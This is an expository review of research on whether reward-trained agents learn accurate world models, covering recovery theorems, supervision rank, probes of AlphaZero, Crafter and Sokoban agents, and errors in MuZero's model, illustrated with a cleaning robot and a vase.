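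The theorem covers generic rewards, meaning almost all of them, but the robot's reward may be an exception. A random reward would assign slightly different values to a clean room with an intact vase and a clean room with a broken one. The robot's reward assigns both the same value. If breaking the vase has no later effect on the floor, this reward is an exception, and so is every other reward that ignores vases. The theorem therefore offers no reassurance when the designer's choice falls among the exceptions for a systematic reason.

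More varied behaviour cannot make up for a lack of varied rewards. Letcher and colleagues constructed environments with four or more states in which no single reward function determines the dynamics, even given the exact Q-values of every policy at every discount factor. Suppose an action leads to one of three final states that give 1, 2 and 3 points. The average reward is 2 points if the three states are equally likely, but it is also 2 points if their probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The agent's later behaviour cannot distinguish these cases, because nothing it does after reaching a final state changes the reward.

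Even independent rewards may constrain a model only weakly if they are nearly alike. Suppose the robot trains on a reward of 1 point for a clean floor, and on a second reward that adds 0.01 points for an intact vase. The true values of fast work are 0.900 and 0.905, and dividing the difference by 0.01 gives the vase's correct chance of survival, 0.5. If the network overestimates the second value by just 0.005, the implied chance rises to 1, and an equal underestimate lowers it to 0. The error bound that Letcher and colleagues derived likewise multiplies the error in the Q-values by a factor that becomes very large when goals are almost redundant. A concern that carries little weight in every reward could therefore stay badly modelled in an agent whose value estimates are nearly perfect.

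### Extracting models from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues recover a model in practice with a procedure they call P-learning. It starts with a guess at the next-state probabilities, computes the Q-values they imply, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the mismatch with the agent's own Q-values. If the goals determine the environment, the starting guess doesn't affect the result. Otherwise, the undetermined part of the recovered model comes from the guess.

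This could mislead an investigator. Suppose someone applies P-learning to the robot that trained only on clean floors, starts with equal chances for the four outcomes, and keeps the probabilities valid throughout. The extracted model will give the vase a 0.5 chance of surviving at either speed. That happens to be right for fast work but is far too low for slow work, where the true chance is 0.99. Both figures come from the investigator's starting guess, because the robot's values contain no information about the vase.

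Having enough goals does not guarantee an accurate model either. With at least as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values has exactly one best-fitting model, even if the agent is half-trained and its Q-values are wrong. The extracted model is accurate only if the Q-values are.

Letcher and colleagues often needed far fewer goals in their experiments than the theory requires. They used three versions of the Four Rooms grid world, which has 68 open cells. When every move succeeded, one noisy reward was enough to recover the dynamics exactly. In a windy version, half of the moves went 90 degrees off course. Policies trained inside a model extracted from four goals came within about 1 per cent of the best possible return on two new tasks, although the researchers gave the extraction procedure the information that a move can reach only neighbouring cells. In a third version, four cells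 sent the agent to a random place in the opposite room, and 20 goals were enough to come within about 0.1 per cent of the best possible return. The new tasks included avoiding cells marked as unsafe, which was not part of the training.

In another experiment, an agent learned to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Its only goals were four target positions for the fingertip. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal at reaching a given angular velocity, although the agent had never been rewarded for this. Across 42 network sizes, the agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

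One experiment used MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It compared an agent trained to reach certain positions with one trained to reach certain speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents may have learned similar models, but the shared errors could also come from the extraction procedure, which was the same for both.

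From these results, Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to encode accurate dynamics for "all dependent environment variables". An arm's velocity is one such variable. It determines where the fingertip will be a moment later, so an agent that misjudged velocity would miss its position targets. The floor does not depend on the vase in this way. The experiments are good evidence that agents learn accurate dynamics for variables that causally affect reward, but they did not test variables that don't.

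### Reading probabilities from choices

Many agents don't compute Q-values, and an outsider may see only what an agent does. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent's choices alone reveal about its environment.

As the vase example showed, an agent can choose correctly even when its model is wrong, so we learn less about the model from the agent's choices than from its values. This limit is severe for myopic agents, which pursue only outcomes that must follow immediately from their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is optimal at every goal of this kind, its policy gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

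Longer goals remove this obstacle under certain conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. It must also be Markov, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities must not change over time. The agent must see the full state and be able to reach every state from every other. Goals are built from steps such as "reach this state next" or "reach this state eventually". Steps can be chained in order or joined by "or", and a goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest chain.

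The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It doesn't have to be optimal, but it must satisfy a regret bound, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, and with a failure rate $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \geq (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

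The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals and observes its first action. Suppose someone resets the room after every job, replacing the vase if necessary, and gives the robot two buttons. It can succeed in either of two ways:

- press the red button, then do 20 fast jobs in which the vase survives at most $k$ times
- press the blue button, then do 20 fast jobs in which the vase survives more than $k$ times

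The robot can't affect whether the vase survives after it presses a button, so only the first choice requires knowing the survival chance. If the true chance is 0.5, the probability of more than 9 survivals in 20 jobs is about 0.59, and the probability of more than 10 is about 0.41. An optimal robot therefore presses blue when $k$ is 9 and red when $k$ is 10. The investigator raises $k$ until the robot switches and finds that it expects about 10 survivals in 20 jobs, which gives an estimated survival chance of 0.5.

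A robot that models vases as unbreakable would still press blue at $k = 19$. It would then succeed only if all 20 vases survived, which happens about once in a million attempts, while pressing red would have made success almost certain. A robot therefore needs to have the odds roughly right to perform well on this series of goals.

Richens and colleagues proved that this kind of questioning recovers every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

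$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, the estimate recovered from an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent on goals of depth 50 has an error of at most 0.11. Raising the failure rate to 50 per cent increases this bound only to 0.14, while keeping it at 10 per cent and extending the depth to 5,000 reduces the bound to 0.011. An unreliable agent can therefore reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

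The bound is less informative for rare events. If fast work had a 1 per cent chance of starting a fire, the bound at depth 50 and a 10 per cent failure rate would be 0.021, more than twice the probability of a fire, so a model in which fires never happen would satisfy it. The depth would have to rise to about 880 before the bound fell to half the true probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited horizons or imperfect performance need not learn every low-probability transition, which is a large exception for anyone worried about accidents.

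They also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$. This suggests that the result doesn't rely on uniformly good performance, at least in a small environment.

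### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes an agent that never randomises and always sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that flipped a coin to choose between the buttons would succeed half the time for every $k$ without knowing anything about vases. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, though with larger constants.

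For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals required. The red-button goal above covers a huge number of sequences of survivals and breakages. A simpler goal covers only two, such as "the vase survives three jobs in a row" or "the vase breaks in five jobs in a row". If $p$ is the chance of survival, an optimal agent's choice shows whether $p^3$ is larger than $(1-p)^5$. Many such comparisons narrow down $p$, and the error shrinks faster than before, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

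The extension to hidden states seems paradoxical because it covers even an agent that can't see anything. But the goals have no deadline, so after pressing a button the robot can act at random and will eventually complete enough fast jobs by chance, though it may never find out that it succeeded. The theorem requires only that the robot knew the odds when it pressed the button.

However, these goals refer to true states, so an attempt counts as a success if the vase survived, whether or not the robot could see it. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know the dynamics at all. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so no one could recover them from it. What can be recovered in less extreme cases is an open question. Many practical rewards are probably closer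 to goals about observations. If the robot's reward for an intact vase comes from a camera, the robot has to predict what the camera will show, but training on that reward doesn't push the model to be right about the vase when it is out of view.

### Whether real goals cover what people care about

All of these results start from a list of states whose meanings the investigator already knows. The investigator writes goals or rewards in terms of those states, and the method recovers the probabilities of moving between them. For example, a recovered model might show that fast work leads from state 12 to state 15 half the time. We can read this as a fact about vases only because someone had already defined state 15 as a room with a broken vase. The theorems therefore don't establish which human concepts a network encodes, or where.

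These results also don't show that the agent uses the model. Richens and colleagues don't claim that their agents plan with it, and they describe their aim as recovering the true dynamics rather than the agent's subjective model. The policy contains the information in the sense that someone could calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices across enough goals. This could be true of a network in which no single component corresponds to a vase. But a policy that chooses well for all of those goals cannot have lost the information.

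The proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes many of the outcomes people care about most, such as a death or a permanent loss of data. The button test works only because someone replaces the vase. If the vase were irreplaceable, the robot could not break it 10 times in 20 jobs, and the proof would not apply. Letcher and colleagues don't need this assumption. Their equations cover irreversible events as long as some of the training rewards depend on them and the agent's values are accurate.

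The most important limit is that training on many goals can force an accurate model of something only if some of the goals concern it. Richens and colleagues define competence over all goals up to a given depth, which includes goals about vases. Their proof needs far fewer, just $n$ simple either-or goals, but these all concern the transition whose probability the investigator wants to know. A robot that can clean any floor in any building, to any deadline, has thousands of goals, but it may have none that require an accurate model of vases. The number of goals is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy. It matters more whether each difference people care about affects the value of at least one goal.

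A goal can depend on a variable it doesn't mention, as with the shards that could jam the robot's brushes. The Reacher agent learned about velocity in the same way, through its effect on position. The more varied an agent's tasks and the longer they last, the more facts about people will affect whether it succeeds. What people intend, what they know and whom they trust would all matter to an agent that works with them every day, and training on many goals probably forces reasonable accuracy about these. The pressure to be accurate is much weaker for harms that are rare or that fall on people who can't affect the agent's success, and it disappears for suffering that never affects the agent's reward.

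A designer could add goals solely to improve the robot's model. The robot might train, perhaps in simulation, on some jobs that reward intact vases and others that reward broken ones, even though no owner would ask for broken vases. This should work for vases, because a simulator can record whether one broke. It would be much harder for fear or dignity, which a designer would have to measure before rewarding, and it would not help with concerns nobody thought to list.

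## Which variables reward-trained networks represent

The proofs about agents with many goals don't show which variables a trained network holds in its latent state. To find out, researchers train networks in worlds whose variables they know. They then train probes to read those variables from the latent state, or change part of the input or latent state and record the effect on the outputs. They often report a probe's accuracy as $R^2$, the share of a variable's variation that the probe's predictions account for. A probe that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0 or less.

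### One value and four variables

Vakalis ran the most direct test, described earlier, in which a model trained to predict a single value kept little of the four variables behind it. These variables change slowly, and a fixed formula draws them into a 64-by-64 image together with a distraction that varies much more. A linear probe can recover the four variables from the raw image with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so if they are missing from the latent state, training must have left them out.

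The model follows the design of DreamerV3. Its latent state has a recurrent part, which carries memory from step to step, and a stochastic part, which the model samples at each step. Vakalis attached a prediction head, a small output network with its own training target, to the stochastic part alone. When the head also received the recurrent part as input, it used that part to predict its target, and the stochastic part encoded the distraction instead of the four variables.

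With a single value as the target, the probe scored 0.10 on the four variables, well below the threshold of 0.372 that Vakalis had set in advance. The value was a fixed weighted sum of these variables, and the probe recovered that sum at 0.487. When the value tracked the distraction instead, the probe recovered the distraction at 0.874. The head and the probe therefore both worked, but the model learned little about the four variables beyond the sum it had to predict.

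The model that had to predict all four variables scored 0.765, but it also used a different form of head and a different target encoding, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of targets. A second experiment isolated this effect by keeping the same kind of head and varying only how many independent quantities it had to predict.

### Supervision rank

Vakalis calls this number the supervision rank. Let $L$ be the list of task variables and $\Sigma_L$ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how far they vary together. Each column of a matrix $U$ holds the weights that define one target, so the targets are $Y = U^\top L$. The supervision rank is

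$$r_{\text{sup}} = \operatorname{rank}(\operatorname{Cov}(Y)) = \operatorname{rank}(U^\top \Sigma_L U)$$

For the cleaning robot, let $L$ contain the condition of the floor and the condition of the vase. A single target that adds the two has rank 1, and separate targets for the floor and the vase have rank 2. Adding their sum as a third target leaves the rank at 2. The rank also depends on the training data. If no vase ever breaks during training, the vase's condition doesn't vary, and the rank falls to 1 even if the vase has its own target.

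The rank is only a count, so two nearly identical rewards also give a rank of 2, even though they may constrain the model only weakly.

In the experiment, a variable counted as present if the probe recovered it clearly better than it did from models trained only on reconstruction or on shuffled targets. The number of variables present matched the supervision rank for ranks one to four. Giving a single target as much weight as a larger set of targets still produced only one variable, because a heavier weight only increases the penalty for errors in the same combination. Shuffling the targets, so that each image was paired with another image's targets, removed the effect at every rank.

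The model's value head gave the same counts when averaged over three training runs. The $R^2$ for all four variables rose from 0.110 with one target to 0.272 with two, 0.469 with three and 0.545 with four. The total loss on the value head also rose with the number of targets, although Vakalis had tried to hold it constant, so these figures are hard to compare. However, the test with a heavier single target suggests that the extra loss did not produce the extra variables.

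Part of this result follows from a theorem that a linear head cannot constrain more independent directions of the latent state than its targets contain. The theorem doesn't rule out the network learning the remaining variables, but the network didn't learn them in this environment because nothing else in the training led it to.

### Variables that need no reward

Vakalis found that reconstruction alone can be enough in a control task without the distraction, where a small network could read all four variables from any single frame with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. The models represented all four variables whether they were trained on reconstruction alone, with one value added, or with a full set of values added. In every paired run, the agent with one value earned at least 90 per cent as much reward as the agent with the full set.

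The images in the distraction experiment also showed the four variables, so being visible isn't enough for a variable to be encoded. The distraction probably accounted for so much of the reconstruction error that encoding anything else would have done little to reduce it. Reconstruction also can't lead a model like MuZero's to encode visible variables, because that model is never trained to reconstruct its observations.

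Models can also use earlier observations to represent variables that the current one doesn't show. In one environment, the recurrent part of the latent state kept a cue that appeared early in an episode and then vanished. This happened regardless of the training target, though the trace faded as the delay grew. In another environment, a model trained without reward inferred a fixed property that no single frame revealed, much as someone might infer friction from how an object slides.

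However, training on observations can miss such a property. Vakalis built an environment in which a hidden coefficient, which differs between episodes, sets how strongly each reading depends on the one before it. A simple regression on products of successive readings recovers the coefficient with an $R^2$ of 0.81, so the information is in the data. Five models learned to predict the next token in sequences that encoded these readings, but probes could not recover the coefficient from any of them.

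The coefficient had little effect on the loss. Vakalis compared an ideal predictor that used only the current frame with one that also inferred the coefficient from the history, and their losses differed by 0.32 to 0.35 per cent of the total prediction loss. A model trained on observations can therefore omit a variable for much the same reason that the cleaning robot's model omits the vase. This was an exploratory analysis of one synthetic environment, and a failed probe doesn't prove that a network contains no information about a variable.

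### Training a concept in

A prediction head brought the coefficient back. Vakalis kept the same architecture, data and number of training steps but added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,(\hat c - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is the true coefficient, $\hat c$ is the head's estimate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the head's error. In one training run with the default $\lambda$, a probe recovered the coefficient from the latent state on new episodes with an $R^2$ of 0.78. In a second run with the same settings, the head memorised the training episodes, and the probe's $R^2$ on new ones was about zero.

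Making $\lambda$ ten times larger fixed the second run, raising its score to 0.73. Next-token prediction got worse by 0.014 nats (the unit of log loss), less than 1 per cent of the total. That is still more than twice the roughly 0.006 nats that perfect use of the coefficient could have saved, so training on prediction alone would not have favoured this solution.

The engineers could use the same method to make the hospital robot represent fear, by adding a head that predicts whether a patient is frightened and training it alongside the reward. The loss in performance might well be small, but the method has the same limits as adding goals to improve a model. Someone would have to judge whether each patient was frightened, and the head would learn that person's mistakes.

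The engineers would have to choose carefully where to attach the head, because Vakalis's first head met its target without changing the part of the latent state under study. A head that reads only the current latent state also does little to train the model's forecasts directly. Applying the head to imagined future states, as MuZero does with its reward and value heads, should train the forecasts too.

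### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and its network was trained to predict only the result of each game and the moves its search preferred. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had learned human chess concepts anyway.

The researchers took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores features such as king safety and piece mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes on each of the network's 20 layers at many stages of the network's training. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games to train the probes and 30,000 others to test them. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on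 random targets.

Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the board. A probe could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an $R^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth layer, once the network had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. When the researchers used differences in piece counts to predict AlphaZero's value estimates, the weight of each piece settled close to its standard value in chess books.

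Other concepts were harder to find. Probes did badly on several concepts concerning pawns, and on a few they scored close to zero throughout. McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes, which could use only a few of a layer's 16,384 numbers, may miss information spread across many squares. Some concepts, such as threats, were readable in the early layers of the trained network but much less so in later ones, perhaps because the network had already used the information or had re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who probed only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never represented these concepts.

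Even a good probe may measure a slightly different concept from the one it was trained to predict. In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors, its prediction was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for this, because its search continues until the exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. The concept the probe measures matches Stockfish's score in most positions and differs where the two programs need different information.

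### Concepts that human experts lacked

A probe can find only concepts for which someone already has labels. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players didn't have. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero's search chose in a position with sequences it rejected, then looked for a direction in the latent state along which the chosen sequence scored higher than the rejected ones at every step, or lower at every step if the plan was to avoid something.

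This produced many candidates. The researchers kept a candidate only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the later one, could learn it from example positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because directions found in AlphaZero's own games described them no better than directions found in human games.

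Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Each test had 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, so together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so it is only modest evidence that the players learned the concepts.

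Most of the concepts that Schut and colleagues describe are unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. In one example, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Reward training can evidently produce concepts that no list of human concepts includes, though experts may be able to learn some of them.

### What a Crafter agent's value function registers

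Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, is a little closer to an open world than chess, where both players see the whole board. The agent sees only its surroundings and has to gather resources, make tools, fight, eat, drink and sleep. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements and gains or loses 0.1 points whenever its health changes.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent to play the game Crafter with PPO. This standard algorithm trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates value. The critic never had to predict observations. After 10 billion training steps, they changed one or two things at a time in the critic's observations and checked whether its value estimates changed as the game's rules imply they should.

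For example, an agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 moments when the agent was about to collect its first diamond. They made four versions of each moment, one for each combination of diamond present or absent and pickaxe present or absent. The critic passed if it gave the highest value to the version with both, which a random ordering would do a quarter of the time.

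| Expected result | States tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Value is highest with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Value is highest with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| A ripe plant gives a higher value than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Visible water adds most value when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| A visible cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

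The critic therefore responds to more than the presence of a diamond. However, the diamond, iron and plant tests all used moments just before the agent collected its reward. A critic could pass these tests by detecting that a reward was imminent, without modelling how the world changes over many steps. All of the tested concepts also affect reward, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to details that don't affect it. The results also come from a single training run.

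Naderi and colleagues also found that, because the agent has no memory, the critic appears to use the inventory as a shortcut for estimating how many achievements remain. They swapped the inventories of early and late moments in the same episode. In 89.1 per cent of 10,000 pairs, the critic assigned both moments a lower value with the later inventory than with the earlier one.

The shortcut makes sense in normal play, because an agent with a pickaxe has already earned the point for making one. But it can hide other things the critic has learned. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, yet the critic typically gives a lower value to a scene with stone when the agent has the pickaxe. From the value alone, an investigator can't tell whether the critic hasn't learned that collecting stone requires a pickaxe, or has learned it but the effect of the inventory outweighs it.

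The agent ended 69 per cent of its episodes by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas it lost 0.1 points each time hunger or thirst reduced its health. In 72 per cent of these cases, the critic's value just before the agent entered the lava was negative. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 points for dying, stopped doing this. Finding that the first agent's network represented death would therefore not have shown that the agent would avoid it.

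### Readable and used

A network may not use the information that a probe finds, so *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) paired probes with tests of behaviour. The researchers studied a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They probed for nine patterns that players teach to beginners. For the patterns that help a player connect, they also built positions that the agent could win only by playing the pattern's moves. By the end of training, the probes could detect these patterns and the agent could use all of them to win. But the researchers didn't test whether the information that the probes found produced the winning moves.

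Changing the latent state tests this more directly. When Schut and colleagues shifted AlphaZero's latent state towards the direction for a known strategic concept, it solved more puzzles that called for that concept. The improvement was largest for the concept directions that had scored best on separate test positions. This is good evidence that the network's choice of moves depends on those directions.

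Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found similar evidence in an agent with no separate world model. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily make a level unsolvable. For each square, the researchers trained a small probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes predicted this far better from the network's latent state than from the board. When the researchers changed the pushes represented in the latent state, the agent's behaviour changed. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also combines probes with interventions, and tests its probes on hard levels that the agent can't solve greedily.

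McGrath and colleagues point out that intervening on a network's internal numbers may put it in a state that never arises in normal play, where its outputs mean little. Changing the input is also difficult, because many concepts can't change alone. For example, if a queen can't move without exposing its king to check, an edit that removes the threat to the queen also changes the king's safety.

The results also apply only to the output that the researchers measured. In Crafter, the edits show which features change the critic's value estimate, but the policy chooses the actions and may respond to different features.

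It is also hard to predict which source of information a network will use. Vakalis built an environment in which the model could infer the same variable from single frames or from a pattern over time, and measured how much the loss would rise without each source. The model relied on single frames even when removing the pattern over time would have raised the loss more, which contradicted the prediction that it would rely on the source whose removal raised the loss more. A model that couldn't learn the variable through reconstruction did learn it from the pattern over time, with a probe $R^2$ of about 0.90. An investigator therefore can't determine where a network gets a variable from the variable's importance to the loss alone.

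### What games and synthetic worlds can show

Games are a favourable setting for finding human concepts. People developed chess concepts because they help players win, and AlphaZero was trained to win the same game. Its training probably strongly favoured representing something close to king safety, whereas a delivery robot's training may not favour representing a patient's dignity. The studies of AlphaZero show that a network can acquire human concepts without human data when those concepts help it earn reward, but they provide little evidence about concepts that don't help.

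Synthetic environments can test those concepts because the designer decides which variables affect the reward. Vakalis could tell that a variable was missing from the latent state only because the experiment had put it in the images. To get this control, the experiments use a small model and an artificial task with linear targets. They show that a network can omit a variable and which training changes restore it, but not how often larger agents omit things that people care about.

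Supervision rank is also harder to apply outside such experiments. Suppose the cleaning robot earns a point only if the floor is clean and the vase is intact. This reward is a single number, but predicting it could push the network to represent both variables, because each one affects the reward only when the other condition is met. Vakalis accordingly limits the one-for-one count to linear targets and treats extending it to other rewards as an open measurement problem. An agent with open-ended tasks probably has many such rewards, and nobody has a complete list of the variables they depend on. Many of these agents also begin as networks pretrained on text, so they may acquire some human concepts before they receive any reward.

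Examining one network also does not settle what its training method will produce. Vakalis trained 20 models with the same architecture, data and schedule, in an experiment near the point where a variable becomes detectable. The probe's score crossed the threshold in nine of them.

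## Where the predictions of reward-trained models fail

As with the vase, a model can represent a variable and still mispredict how it will change. To test predictions, researchers start the model and the real environment in the same situation, give both the same actions, and compare them after a number of steps. The model's sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. In agents trained on reward, rollouts are usually accurate for a few steps of the agent's normal behaviour, but they become less accurate over longer sequences and under actions the agent rarely takes.

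### MuZero's predictions of its own rewards

An early close measurement came from He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 MuZero agents on cart-pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, a game of landing a small spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so each sequence of actions had one correct result. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the error

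$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward that the model predicts. This is a lenient test, because it ignores everything about the environment except the rewards MuZero was trained to predict.

When the agents followed their own policies, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the horizon lengths used in training (10 steps in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). MuZero's model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

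The researchers then tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in cart-pole and 4 actions in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's prediction error for that sequence. The starting states all came from the agents' own play, so unfamiliar actions were enough to cause errors even in familiar situations.

They also used models saved at different points in training to evaluate the same agent's earlier and later policies. Each model was most accurate about the policy the agent had when that model was saved. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

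### How the search avoids the model's errors

MuZero plays well despite these errors, partly because its search rarely explores the actions they affect. The network suggests a probability $\hat p(a)$ for each action, known as the policy prior. At each point in the search, MuZero explores the action with the highest score

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\hat p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $Q(z,a)$ is the value found for the action so far, $N(z,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term raises the score of actions the search has rarely tried, but only in proportion to their prior probability.

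Suppose the hospital robot uses this search at a junction. It nearly always takes the main corridor, so the prior is 0.98 for that corridor and 0.02 for the laundry corridor. The model correctly values the main corridor at 0.8 but wrongly values the laundry corridor at 0.9. If untried actions start with a value of 0, the search will explore the main corridor about 1,000 times before it tries the laundry corridor, so the model's error has no effect on a search of a few hundred simulations. With equal priors, the search would try the laundry corridor by its fourth simulation and would soon choose it more often than the main corridor.

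He et al. tested this by replacing the prior with equal probabilities. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model. This unguided search worked to some degree in cart-pole, but much worse than the same search with the game's true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

With the prior restored, planning did better than the prior alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was much smaller than with the true rules. Planning did not improve on the prior in Breakout. A check in cart-pole confirmed that the prior kept the search on sequences where the model made smaller errors.

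The full MuZero, which also uses its value network, did clearly better with planning than without it in all three games. It could therefore have succeeded even if its model contributed little to finding new policies.

Prediction errors can also cancel out. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, and added a decoder that turned latent states back into boards or screens. In 9×9 Go, individual value predictions became less accurate as rollouts grew longer, but averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. In Pong, averaging made little difference.

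Neither protection is complete. Guei and colleagues found that larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. A larger search includes more sequences that the model predicts wrongly, so extra planning can make a decision worse.

### Testing for a faithful model

MuZero's training never asked it to predict the environment's state, so a stricter test is whether its kind of model does so anyway. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, call a latent model faithful if its latent state moves as the environment does. In a deterministic environment, this means

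$$\hat f(\phi(s), a) = \phi(T(s,a))$$

where $T$ is the environment's true transition, $\phi$ is the encoder and $\hat f$ is the model's own step. Encoding a situation and then imagining an action should give the same latent state as taking the action and then encoding the result.

Their measure of this is latent rollout consistency (LRC). For each test episode $e$, let $\hat z_{e,H}$ be the latent state that the model predicts after $H$ steps, $z_{e,H}$ the one it computes from the real observations, and $\bar z_H$ the average of the latter across episodes. Written compactly,

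$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, or 100 per cent. A model that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A high LRC doesn't show that the latent state contains what matters, because a network that tracked only a clock could predict its own latent states perfectly. So Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained probes to recover positions and velocities. They report each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels, so 100 per cent means the probe did no better than the control.

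They tested three families of model on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. TD-MPC2 learns from reward and value and by predicting its own next latent state. DreamerV3 learns from images and reward. LeWM predicts its own next latent state and receives no reward at all. Some versions received the simulator's true state, others only pixels. These are some of the results for the cart and pole:

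| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 1.18% |
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 2.28% |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 0.73% |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 | 1.81% |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 | 1.28% |

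The two versions of TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward, and a probe could read velocity from both almost perfectly. But after 30 steps the first had an LRC of 83.4 per cent and the second had an LRC of 5.0 per cent, which means the second could not predict its own latent state that far ahead.

A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the network has to infer velocity from several images. With three ordinary images and no added velocities, TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps was only 29.6 per cent, and DreamerV3, which combines images through its memory, scored 63.8 per cent. Velocity was hard to recover in all three families, with errors between 9.5 and 11.5 per cent, while LeWM's error for position was slightly above 1 per cent.

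The paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. On the cart and pole, LeWM solved the task from the true state with nearly perfect rollouts. The discussion more cautiously describes the results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model.

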